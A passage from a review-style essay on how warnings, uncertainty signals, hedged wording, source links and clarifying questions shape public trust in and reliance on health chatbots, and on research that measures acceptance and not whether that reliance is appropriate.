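Everyone then read the same five conversations with answers from GPT-5.2, on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards they completed an 11-item trust scale and rated how confident they were in deciding when to use such a model for health.

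Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 in the control group and 2.73 among people who had read cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the control group would report more trust about 62% of the time. Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones.

Explaining why models fail had no significant effect (p = 0.07). The estimate was a further drop of 0.21 standard deviations, which was just significant in a second test, so a small effect is possible. Neither kind of card made people more confident about when to rely on a model. Confidence averaged 3.97 in the control group and 3.85 among card readers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

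### Who changed, and for which tasks

The researchers measured participants' knowledge of language models with two questions. In the control group, the people who knew least trusted the models most and were most certain about when to rely on them. The cards lowered trust more among these people, which brought their trust closer to that of better-informed participants. Confidence rose only among participants with more knowledge, and fell most among those who said they don't enjoy thinking hard about complex problems.

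The paper reports ten of these exploratory comparisons. Only the link between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Two questions are also a weak basis for judging who understands AI.

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using a language model and a traditional web search for five kinds of task. The table shows how far the cards shifted their preference away from the model.

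| Task | Shift away from the model (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a condition or impairment | 0.30 | 0.008 |
| Medical questions | 0.29 | 0.006 |
| Therapeutic mental-health support | 0.25 | 0.055 |
| Healthy lifestyle advice | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Emotional companionship | 0.07 | 0.60 |

People still preferred the model to web search for companionship after reading the cards. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people want immediate, non-judgemental company and notice these qualities more easily than the risks. If so, a warning about factual errors gives a lonely person little reason to stop talking to a chatbot. It may also not make her more cautious if she later asks the same chatbot about her antidepressants.

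### Whether lower trust was better trust

Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a corrective for miscalibrated trust. Their evidence is that the cards brought the least informed people's trust closer to that of the best informed. The best informed people's trust is a reasonable guess at the right level, but knowing how language models work is different from knowing how often GPT-5.2 is right about arthritis. No professional had checked the five conversations, so nobody knows whether a trust level of 3.13 was too high or too low for them.

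Participants in the experiment also didn't have to decide whether to follow answers, some right and some wrong. The cards could have made people better at spotting errors, or just more reluctant to trust any answer. The trust scores would look the same in both cases.

The scale and the cards also covered more than accuracy. Some items asked whether participants would give the model their name, address and phone number, or whether it was interested in their well-being. In one of the researchers' example conversations, someone was planning a family with a "partner", and the model assumed the partner was a husband. That is a real failing, but it has little bearing on how accurately the model answers questions about warfarin. A reader who saw it could reasonably trust the model less without being any better able to judge its answers about drugs.

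Besides seeing a differently worded warning, the card readers had just spent several minutes reading, rating and writing about failures, while the control group went straight to the conversations. Part of the drop in trust may come from having failures fresh in mind, and that part could fade within days. The comparison between general and health-specific cards is better controlled because both groups read cards. It supports the narrower conclusion that people respond more to risks in the area they are thinking about.

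The result for confidence is also hard to interpret. The researchers hoped that confidence would rise, but the people who knew least were the most confident to begin with, so becoming less sure might have been an improvement for them.

In written comments on the cards, many participants said they already knew that AI makes mistakes but had not realised how convincing the mistakes could be. One had thought some of the example answers were fine until the card explained what was wrong with them, which suggests that examples can teach people something a general notice can't. But others drew false conclusions, such as that a model that mentioned a user's age must be secretly collecting data. A few dismissed the examples because their own chatbot, in one case a paid version, seemed much better.

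A common lesson was to be careful and verify important information. Participants rarely wrote what they would verify or how.

### When a warning doesn't lower trust

A message about limitations doesn't always make people more suspicious. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, 418 UK adults judged the skin classifier's predictions after receiving one of five introductions. One group saw no examples. Three groups saw two example predictions each, either two confident ones, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo of a mole could greatly change the result.

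The group that learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than the group with no examples, with average ratings of about 73 out of 100 compared with 67. A check confirmed that the group told about the weakness had taken in the message.

The message itself may have contributed little to the difference, because the group that saw the same two examples without it averaged 71, which was not significantly different from 73. Seeing worked examples may have made the classifier seem more familiar or easier to understand. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no significant difference either.

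Openness about limits could also raise trust by making a system seem more honest. Zhou and colleagues mention a related finding that certificates for AI systems raised people's trust before they used a system and made them less vigilant. A list of weaknesses might affect some users similarly, though Ventura and colleagues did not test this.

The message had an inconsistent effect on calibration. On three of the six measures of the classifier's performance, but not the others, the gap between trust and performance differed significantly between the group with the message and the group with no examples. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right.

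This warning could be more useful at home than it was in the experiment. Someone who knows that blur and lighting can change the result can retake the photo and see whether the score changes. The participants judged fixed images, so they could not retake them.

### Why a warning needs something to do

Researchers who study warnings about smoking, disease and natural hazards have long distinguished how people judge a threat from how they judge the recommended response. In the communication researcher Kim Witte's Extended Parallel Process Model, people first judge how serious a danger is and whether it applies to them, and they ignore the message if the danger seems minor or remote. If it seems real, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they are able to take it. They tend to act if they think both are true. Otherwise they still feel threatened, and they tend to cope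 by avoiding the subject, playing down the danger or dismissing the warning.

Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers that broadly fits this account. Messages that aroused fear were generally effective, and more so when they also explained how to respond.

A smoker can act on a smoking warning by quitting, but a user who reads that AI can make mistakes still has a question and needs an answer. The man on warfarin can't tell from the notice whether the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen is one of the mistakes. If his doctor's office is closed and he doesn't know where else to look, he may ignore the notice and take the ibuprofen. Or he may decide that chatbots are useless and ignore even correct advice to avoid it.

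Telling a user to see a doctor is better, but some people turn to chatbots because they can't reach or afford a doctor. For them, a warning would need to name a source they can use, such as the leaflet in the medicine box, a pharmacist or a free advice line.

Zhou and colleagues recommend tailoring each warning to the kind of question asked. The warning would explain why such questions are difficult for the model, which other sources are available and when to involve a professional. For the man with the bad back, it might read: "Chatbots can miss drug interactions, especially if you haven't listed everything you take. Check the leaflet or ask a pharmacist before adding a painkiller."

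That notice also explains why the model fails, but it names a cause the user can fix, which is missing details. The cards explained that a model composes text from probabilities. It does this in every answer, so knowing about it doesn't tell the user what to do differently. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, participants often left out facts that the models needed, and a reminder to list all medicines might make the answer itself more accurate. This fits what risk researchers call the mental models approach, in which a warning should give people a working picture of how the danger arises and what matters for their decision. The mechanism cards attempted this, but perhaps explained the wrong part of the process.

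Stating the risk in numbers would also help. Health communicators usually recommend a plain frequency, such as 3 in 100. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is impossible for general chatbots, because people can ask anything and nobody can count how often a prompt leads to harm. That is true of chatbots overall, but less true of narrow, common questions. A company could test its model on several hundred frequently combined drugs, worded as patients word them, and publish how many dangerous pairs it missed. It would need to update the figure with each new model.

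The action a warning recommends also has to be safe when the chatbot is right. The voice assistant's instruction to talk to a physician before acting makes sense for a new painkiller, but it would have been harmful for Ayrin Santoso's mother, who had suddenly lost her sight and whom ChatGPT rightly urged to get help. Warnings about medical answers should therefore exempt advice to seek emergency care, because waiting to check could do more harm than an unnecessary trip to hospital.

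## Signals about a single answer: uncertainty, sources and checking

A general warning gives the man on warfarin no information about the specific answer he received. He might do better with an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right, or a link to a page he can compare it with.

### Where an uncertainty figure comes from

A language model writes its reply one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every piece that could come next, and developers can record the probability of the one it used. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used these probabilities to calculate an uncertainty figure for each word. When a word consisted of several pieces, they subtracted the geometric mean of the pieces' probabilities from 1. For example, if a drug name had three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the geometric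 mean would be about 0.71 and the uncertainty 29%.

This figure measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the claim is true. If "avoid" and "skip" each have a probability of 0.5, either word will look uncertain even though the advice is the same. But a popular medical myth could consist entirely of high-probability words.

Developers can also instruct the model to give a percentage for its confidence in its answer, or in each step of its reasoning. This is easy to add and works with almost any model. But the model generates "90%" the same way it generates the rest of the reply, and these percentages are often too high, even when the answer is wrong.

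A third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how many replies agree in meaning. If eight of ten replies tell the man to avoid ibuprofen and two allow it, agreement is 80%. Differences in wording no longer matter, but the method needs ten replies instead of one, and a model that has learned a mistake may repeat it all ten times.

Developers can correct raw confidence figures by comparing them with answers whose accuracy they have checked. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled 7,059 words, sentences and passages from 150 AI-written texts as supported or unsupported, with the help of web searches and another AI model. They then fitted a formula that converts word probabilities into the chance that a passage is supported. The texts were biographies and explanations of events and science, so a health chatbot would need its own correction.

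### How a badly calibrated figure misleads

A confidence figure is well calibrated if answers marked 90% are right nine times in ten. Suppose a chatbot marks every answer about drug combinations 90% but gets only 60% of them right. Someone who believes the figure will expect one answer in ten to be wrong, when in fact four in ten are.

Well-calibrated confidence figures do not necessarily help users spot wrong answers. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time and puts "80%" on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the figure is no more useful for identifying the wrong answers than a blanket warning.

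In the earlier invented example, the chatbot marked 16 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones as "unsure", and User A did well by following only the unmarked answers. Suppose an overconfident chatbot marks the same 8 right answers but only 4 of the wrong ones. By the same rule, she would follow 72 right answers and 16 wrong ones. With no signal, she followed 76 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so the poor signal makes her follow four fewer right answers and no fewer wrong ones.

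In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI, and 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice. But the eight people they interviewed disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely it matched its source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to, which would make an overconfident figure especially risky for her.

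Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer. Some saw a question about the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, and the wrong version of the answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Others saw a question about gardening or physics. Participants rated answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.62 for those with a low-confidence signal. The gap is small given that the numerical signals were 85% and 30%. However, each person saw only one answer, so they had no other confidence level to compare with the one they were shown. The ratings also don't show whether anyone would have taken the dose.

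### "I'm not sure, but..."

Doubt expressed in words can have a much larger effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers to non-medical questions when the answers began in different ways. People relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those beginning "I am certain it's". Small changes in wording also mattered. People relied on 52% of answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% of those beginning "I'm pretty certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 responses.

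Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedged AI replies to medical questions. Their 404 US participants answered eight hard yes-or-no questions and could use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw replies adapted from Microsoft Copilot's July 2023 answers, and half of these replies were wrong. In one of these groups, half the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one.

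| Group | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 89% | 67% | 64% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 89% | 60% | 68% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 90% | 52% | 73% |
| No AI | 78% | 35% | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly raised people's accuracy compared with no hedges, mainly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges did not raise accuracy significantly, but the difference between the two kinds of hedge was not significant either. The results are therefore better evidence that first-person hedges help than that they work better than impersonal ones.

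d' was about 1.2 with first-person hedges and 0.8 without any. The improvement is surprising because a randomly placed hedge gives no information about which answers are wrong. More checking probably explains part of it. People in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

The first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", may also have worked partly as a general warning about the system, leading people to look elsewhere. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, 44% of the first-person group still answered correctly, compared with about 33% in both the impersonal group and the group with no hedges. The first-person group was also more likely to attribute the hedges to the AI's own limitations (21%, compared with 7% in the impersonal group). These comparisons are exploratory.

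Hedging an answer mostly made people less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. An impersonal hedge reduced agreement with wrong answers from 67% to 52%, but it also reduced agreement with right answers from 95% to 83%. If only the wrong answers had been hedged and people had reacted the same way, they would have agreed with 95% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones. Hedging therefore can't have its full benefit unless the chatbot can estimate its own uncertainty well.

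People without the AI were more accurate and finished faster than people who had the AI without hedges. About 93% of those without the AI searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who had it, so the AI largely replaced searching. It was also wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate chatbot, they would do better than the group without AI once the chatbot was right on about 75% of such questions, or about 58% if it used first-person hedges.

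However, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. Their average willingness was 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, compared with 3.25 with no hedges and 3.36 with impersonal hedges.

### Uncertainty for an answer, a step or a word

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed uncertainty information helps. Their 192 US participants answered eight hard medical questions with access to replies from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Nearly all the participants had degrees, and none had a medical job. They could open the links in each reply or search the web in a panel beside it.

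A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. Another quarter saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the answer with less probable words shaded red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | Accuracy |
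|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

Shading individual words raised the odds that people agreed with the model by a factor of 1.6. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the model was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. People became easier to convince, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') changed little, staying close to 1 both on these figures and on the slightly different ones in the paper's table. They may have taken the unshaded words to be safe, when the lack of shading showed only that the wording was predictable.

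The diagram of reasoning steps did not change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it opened links for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% among those who saw no uncertainty information. The size of the drop in link use is uncertain because the paper's estimates vary between analyses. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people relied on the diagram instead of checking. One participant said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information.

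But less checking isn't necessarily worse. People who saw the diagram were about as accurate as the people who checked more. They also searched the web more often when the model was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%), so the diagram may have helped them choose which answers to check. It may also have made some people complacent, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

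Showing uncertainty for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their own answers, by 0.23 and 0.40 standard deviations respectively. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The researchers wanted to test what current models produce, so they did not select replies with good uncertainty figures, and they note that models' figures often understate uncertainty. Better-calibrated figures might have helped more. The questions were also hard to check. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

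The three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The figures for individual words came from probabilities, while the others came from the model's own statements, and a red-shaded paragraph looks very different from a bar or a diagram. The experiment therefore can't show which of these differences made people agree more.

### Whether links help people who don't open them

The best test of sources used general-knowledge questions rather than medical ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The AI was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

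| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

When participants saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Links also raised d', a measure of how well participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones, from −0.3 to 0.15.

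However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one for every question that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people were more likely to click. Even people who opened a link usually answered incorrectly in these cases, although the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate.

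Links reduced agreement with wrong answers, but they also made answers look better supported and gave some people false reassurance. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, and their rating of the AI's justification from 2.8 to 3.9.

All the links in this experiment were real and relevant. Kim and colleagues cite evaluations in which AI search engines often attached sources that didn't support their statements, and a medical case study in which ChatGPT invented references. A bad link could still reassure users without helping them judge the answer, but the experiment did not test this.

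The explanation for a wrong answer sometimes contradicts itself. One explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions could explain part of this gap. A chatbot could highlight contradictions automatically, and users would need no medical knowledge to understand them.

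*The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) tested 57 people in Britain and the EU using a chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. One of the chatbot's three replies contained a false statement, and every reply had two links to accurate information. Two thirds of the participants opened none of the links.

A friendlier or more scientific persona had no significant effect on trust, accuracy or how often people agreed with the chatbot, though the researchers had hoped it would help. People with the friendly version loaded source pages more often, but this finding could depend on a few unusual people, because four participants loaded them more than 20 times each while the typical participant loaded none.

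Participants' comments help explain why clicks are so rare. One participant was satisfied partly because the chatbot had supplied links, but she or he hadn't checked them. Another used chatbots to get information in one place, and would have gone to Google if they had wanted separate web pages. In Warren and colleagues' interviews, people preferred to see an excerpt from the source, which takes less effort than opening a page. For the man on warfarin, the excerpt could be the sentence about painkillers from his medicine's leaflet, provided the chatbot copied it rather than generated it.

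People may also overstate how much they check a chatbot's sources, so surveys that ask about this may produce figures that are too high. In the medical hedging experiment, participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for roughly two thirds of the answers, but according to the logs they had opened links for only about a third. One participant said it was enough for a link's title to match the AI's answer.

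### Tools and questions that change how people check

Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own judgment first. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found that designs that encourage deliberation can reduce overreliance, although people like them less.

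Mei and colleagues instead tried to make checking easier. Their tool, U-Lens, lists the most doubtful parts of a long answer, explains why each is doubtful and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used it to review AI-written texts, such as biographies and explanations of science, and could make only five checks per text. They also reviewed a text in which each sentence had only a label for low, medium or high support.

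With U-Lens, participants wasted an average of 0.13 checks on statements that were correct, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged the statements they checked correctly 72.5% of the time, up from 62.5% with the labels, but a difference that size could be due to chance in such a small group. The researchers counted wasted checks but not missed errors, so a user who relied on the list could still have overlooked mistakes that weren't on it.

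Clarifying questions can prevent errors by drawing out details that users leave out, such as that they take warfarin. But the questions may make people less careful with the answer that follows.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with everyday decisions such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. Each of their 180 participants received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the instructions. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. These participants felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the wrong ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown that they relied on it more.

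People who had answered the assistant's questions were especially likely to accept a mistake on a topic it had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, follow that preference and still miss the installation deadline. Similarly, a health chatbot might ask the man with the bad back whether he prefers tablets or a gel, then recommend ibuprofen tablets. He would see that it had followed his preference for tablets but might not notice that it had ignored his warfarin. No one in this experiment asked about health. The participants who answered questions also received recommendations tailored to their answers, so either the questions or the tailoring could have made them less careful.

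Clarifying questions reduce harm only if they prevent enough errors to offset any increase in how often users follow wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 wrong answers in 100 and a user follows 60% of the wrong ones, or 6. If clarifying questions cut the wrong answers to 6 but she now follows 80% of them, she will follow about 5. If they cut the wrong answers only to 8 and she still follows 80%, she will follow more than 6 and be slightly worse off than without the questions.

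## Designing for acceptance or for appropriate reliance

In the medical hedging experiment, "I'm not sure, but" made people more accurate and less willing to use the chatbot. A team that measured only willingness would have dropped the hedge. Critics worry that much trust research similarly focuses on acceptance. Baseman and colleagues write that a large share of it ends by recommending ways to make a particular health technology seem more trustworthy. Everett notes in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that computer scientists hope to build AI that people will trust, so that more people adopt it.

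### The technology acceptance model

Much of this research builds on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s to explain why people do or don't use new software at work. *Factors influencing the acceptance of medical AI chat assistants* explains that people's beliefs about whether a system is useful and easy to use shape their attitude to using it. That attitude shapes their intention to use it, which in turn shapes actual use. Later versions added influences such as other people's opinions, and health researchers have added trust, privacy worries and the perceived risk of illness.

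The model suits office software because a clerk usually notices whether a spreadsheet helps, so perceived usefulness is a fair guide to real usefulness. But the man on warfarin could find a chatbot's wrong answer about ibuprofen very useful, and the model has no variable for whether the answer was right.

In a typical survey, people try a chatbot or think of one they know, then rate statements about it. The researchers fit a statistical model in which perceived human-likeness or intelligence predicts trust, and trust predicts intention to use. *Why do I use generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) to seek health information?* follows this pattern, starting from beliefs about competence, convenience and human-likeness. People normally answer everything in one sitting, so a good general impression can raise all their ratings together. The researchers take the direction of these relationships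 from theory, but it could also run the other way, because people who already intend to use a chatbot may rate it more favourably.

Some researchers count reliance as a form of acceptance. *When chatbots are perceived as “understanding”* defines acceptance of a mental-health chatbot as willingness to keep using it, recommend it or rely on it. By that measure, a design succeeds if people rely on the chatbot more, whether its advice is good or bad.

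### A health app in China

For one recent survey, 416 people in China tried iFlytek Xiaoyi, a health assistant built on a medical language model. Each completed at least three tasks, such as asking about a drug or looking for a diagnosis, and uploaded a record as proof. They then rated how intelligent, humanlike, useful and risky the app seemed and how much they trusted it, and said whether they intended to use it.

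People who found the app more intelligent tended to consider it more useful, more competent and less risky. Those who found it more humanlike believed more strongly in its goodwill and honesty. Perceived usefulness, competence and goodwill predicted intention to use the app, but perceived honesty did not.

Nobody compared these ratings with the quality of the answers. If the app wrongly told a user that two drugs were safe together and she believed it, she would probably rate it as competent and low in risk, and her ratings would count as a success. A user who caught the mistake would lower the scores. The researchers had asked for records of the conversations, so doctors could perhaps have graded the answers.

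The researchers recommend citing reliable sources and showing confidence levels, partly because these should make the app seem more intelligent and less risky. Both features could help users catch errors. But if the goal is to reduce perceived risk, the most effective design would always show high confidence, even when the advice is wrong.

The result for honesty is also a concern, because an honest chatbot admits its limits. A company that cared only about intended use would have little reason to make its chatbot more honest. The researchers recognise this danger and call for human oversight and decision logs that others can audit.

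### A vaccination chatbot in Germany

Greulich, Pietrantoni and colleagues (2022), in *Ready for Take-off?*, compared two chatbots that advised travellers on vaccinations to learn which design would lead to greater satisfaction and customer loyalty. One had a name and a drawn human figure, greeted, thanked and praised users, and told them about itself. The other had none of these features. The participants were 78 German-speaking adults.

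The table shows the links in their model. A coefficient of 0.5 between two ratings means that a person whose first rating is one standard deviation higher tends to have a second rating half a standard deviation higher, with the model's other predictors held constant.

| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Humanlike design → sense of a social presence | 0.28 |
| Social presence → belief in competence | 0.61 |
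| Social presence → belief in goodwill | 0.63 |
| Social presence → belief in honesty | 0.55 |
| Competence → trust | 0.35 |
| Goodwill → trust | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Honesty → trust | 0.49 |
| Social presence → satisfaction | 0.34 |
| Trust → satisfaction | 0.38 |

Only the top row compares the two chatbots; the other rows show associations between ratings given by the same people. Multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the results gives an implied effect of the humanlike design on trust of about 0.16. If equal numbers of people used each chatbot, that is a difference in trust of roughly 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups. This estimate is no more reliable than the associations used to calculate it.

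Honesty had the strongest link with trust here, and goodwill had no significant link. In the Chinese survey, goodwill predicted intention but honesty did not. Trust and intention are different outcomes, but a designer would struggle to find a consistent lesson in these results even about how to gain users' acceptance.

Greulich and colleagues acknowledge that wrong advice could harm a traveller's health. They treat the positive ratings despite that risk as a sign that people will readily accept such chatbots, and they recommend a humanlike design. But a traveller whose chatbot left yellow fever off her list could still agree with the questionnaire's statement that users can expect good advice from the system, because she would have no reason to disagree until she reached the border or fell ill.

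Travel vaccination would suit a better test because health authorities publish recommendations for each destination. The researchers could have left a vaccine off half the lists and counted how many people noticed with each design.

Recommendations can also go further than the results. In *Digital health information-seeking behaviors and trust in AI-based physician chatbots*, Alzghaibi, Mughal and colleagues (2026) surveyed 322 people with high blood pressure in Saudi Arabia. They report that people who considered self-assessment tools more reliable trusted physician chatbots less. Yet they conclude the opposite and call institutional trust "a prerequisite for effective AI chatbot adoption".

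### How often researchers measure reliance

Alon and Levkovich reviewed 27 studies of people seeking health information from generative AI. Nineteen examined intention to use it and 13 actual use. Seven examined trust or credibility, six examined whether people verified the information, and four examined reliance. Only one recorded what people did afterwards, such as asking a doctor for a test or taking a medicine. Just two were experiments, and none examined verification in cancer or chronic disease.

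Reviews of related fields show a similar imbalance. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of humanlike agents, found 46 studies that used only self-reports and seven that used objective measures, such as whether people followed advice. In five of those seven, participants responded to scenarios or static images rather than interacting with an agent. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* reports that researchers who study care robots for older people sometimes use acceptance questionnaires as a substitute for measuring trust.

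Research on clinicians is only somewhat better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Forty-one used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour and six used a calibration measure. The reviewers warn against treating a rise in reported trust as evidence of appropriate reliance.

None of these reviews counts how many studies of health chatbots and the public scored right and wrong advice separately, the number needed to settle the charge. The available counts show that acceptance is the most commonly measured outcome, but not why researchers chose it. Cost may be one reason, since using an intention scale is much cheaper than paying doctors to mark answers. The reviews also omit several experiments with planted errors, including the one in Rajasthan, because they are too recent or outside the reviews' scope.

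### From higher trust to more wrong advice

What researchers measure can influence what designers build, so the charge goes beyond questionnaires. It can be set out as an argument:

1. A design counts as a success if it raises trust or intended use.
2. People who trust a chatbot more, or use it more, follow more of its advice.
3. The design is as persuasive on wrong answers as on right ones.
4. A successful design therefore also makes people follow more wrong advice.

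Trust and following advice are only loosely linked. Clarifying questions, for instance, led people to accept more wrong recommendations without raising their general trust in the assistant. Each design has to be tested to see whether it is equally persuasive when its answers are right and when they are wrong. A warm tone was almost equally persuasive in both cases, roughly doubling the odds that people agreed. The health department's voice in Rajasthan was not, but workers liked it least, so a designer who went by preference would have rejected it.

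Even if every premise is true, the conclusion covers only the chatbot's wrong advice. Without the chatbot, a user might have followed worse advice from a forum. The chatbot also gives her right advice, and the argument doesn't establish whether the benefit of that outweighs the harm from the wrong advice.

Designing for acceptance could in some cases lead designers towards less supervised answers. In *The Impact of Chatbot Type and Normative Messaging on Chatbot Usage Intention*, Liao, Madeo and colleagues (2026) described a chatbot about cancer prevention and genetic risk to 1,000 US adults. Some read that it used AI to personalise information, and others that a health care team had scripted it to keep the information consistent. People trusted the AI version more (p = 0.008) and were more inclined to use it (p = 0.02).

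A designer who followed those scores might replace answers that professionals wrote in advance with answers that nobody reviews. People may have liked the AI for its promise of personalised answers, and it might still be the better product if those answers were accurate. But the trial didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show which chatbot people should use.

### When persuading people to follow more advice helps

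Trust researchers can reply that people also lose out when they ignore good advice. These losses are harder to see than the harm from overreliance. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, mention a patient who spent weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after following a chatbot's dietary advice. But nobody writes a case report about a woman who would have gone to hospital in time if she had believed the chatbot. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

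A simple rule shows when raising acceptance would help these people. Suppose a design persuades users to follow some extra answers without helping them choose which ones. If p is the share of those answers that are right, the design does more good than harm only if:

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

Benefit here means how much better off a user is if she follows a right answer than if she ignores it, and harm means how much worse off she is if she follows a wrong answer than if she ignores it. In the table, which covers 100 extra answers, each right answer counts as 1 unit of benefit and each wrong one as 10 units of harm.

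| Share of right answers (p) | Total benefit | Total harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95 | 50 | +45 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 200 | −120 |

If wrong advice does ten times as much harm as right advice does good, a design that persuades users to follow a chatbot's advice is worth having only if the advice is right more than 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. Below that break-even point, the same design is harmful. If the benefit were ten times the harm, as it might be for advice to go to hospital with a suspected stroke, the break-even point would fall to about 9%.

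The relevant share can differ from the chatbot's overall accuracy. In the earlier invented example, User A already followed 76 of 80 right answers and 16 of 20 wrong ones, so a friendlier persona could only persuade her to follow the remaining four right and four wrong answers. For those eight, p is 0.5, although the chatbot was right 80% of the time. People with any discernment have already accepted many of the better answers, so the ones left for extra persuasion tend to be worse.

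Chatbots that give vetted advice on a narrow subject meet the rule more easily. The chatbot in Langevin and colleagues' experiment was meant to help women book a recommended mammogram, so intention to use it is close to the outcome that matters. A travel-vaccination chatbot could also qualify if doctors had checked its content. But vetted content can still be wrong for a particular person. The yellow fever vaccine contains a live virus and can be dangerous for people with severely weakened immune systems, so the chatbot would have to ask about immune problems and the user would have to answer correctly.

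Another reply is that people have to accept a tool before they can use it well. Liao and colleagues defend intention to use a tool as the psychological step immediately before adoption. This is a good reason to measure intention, especially for a clinic's chatbot that patients never open. The reason is weaker for general assistants, which about a third of American adults already consult about health. With these assistants, researchers can learn more from what people do with the answers.

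### Being trusted and being trustworthy

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to calls for more trust in general. In her view, people should trust only those who are trustworthy, and institutions should give them good evidence for telling who is. A nurse's uniform on an avatar may raise trust, but it is poor evidence of whether the avatar's answers are reliable. If a system works badly for people like a particular user, that user's mistrust is warranted, and a design that overcomes it does not help them.

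Jaidka and Cai draw on a related idea from computer science, that trust in a system is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Two people might both correctly expect a chatbot to be right 90% of the time, one because she has read its test results and the other because she likes its voice. Their trust is equally well calibrated. If an update then cuts the chatbot's accuracy to 70%, new test results could correct the first person's trust, but the second would have no reason to change her mind.

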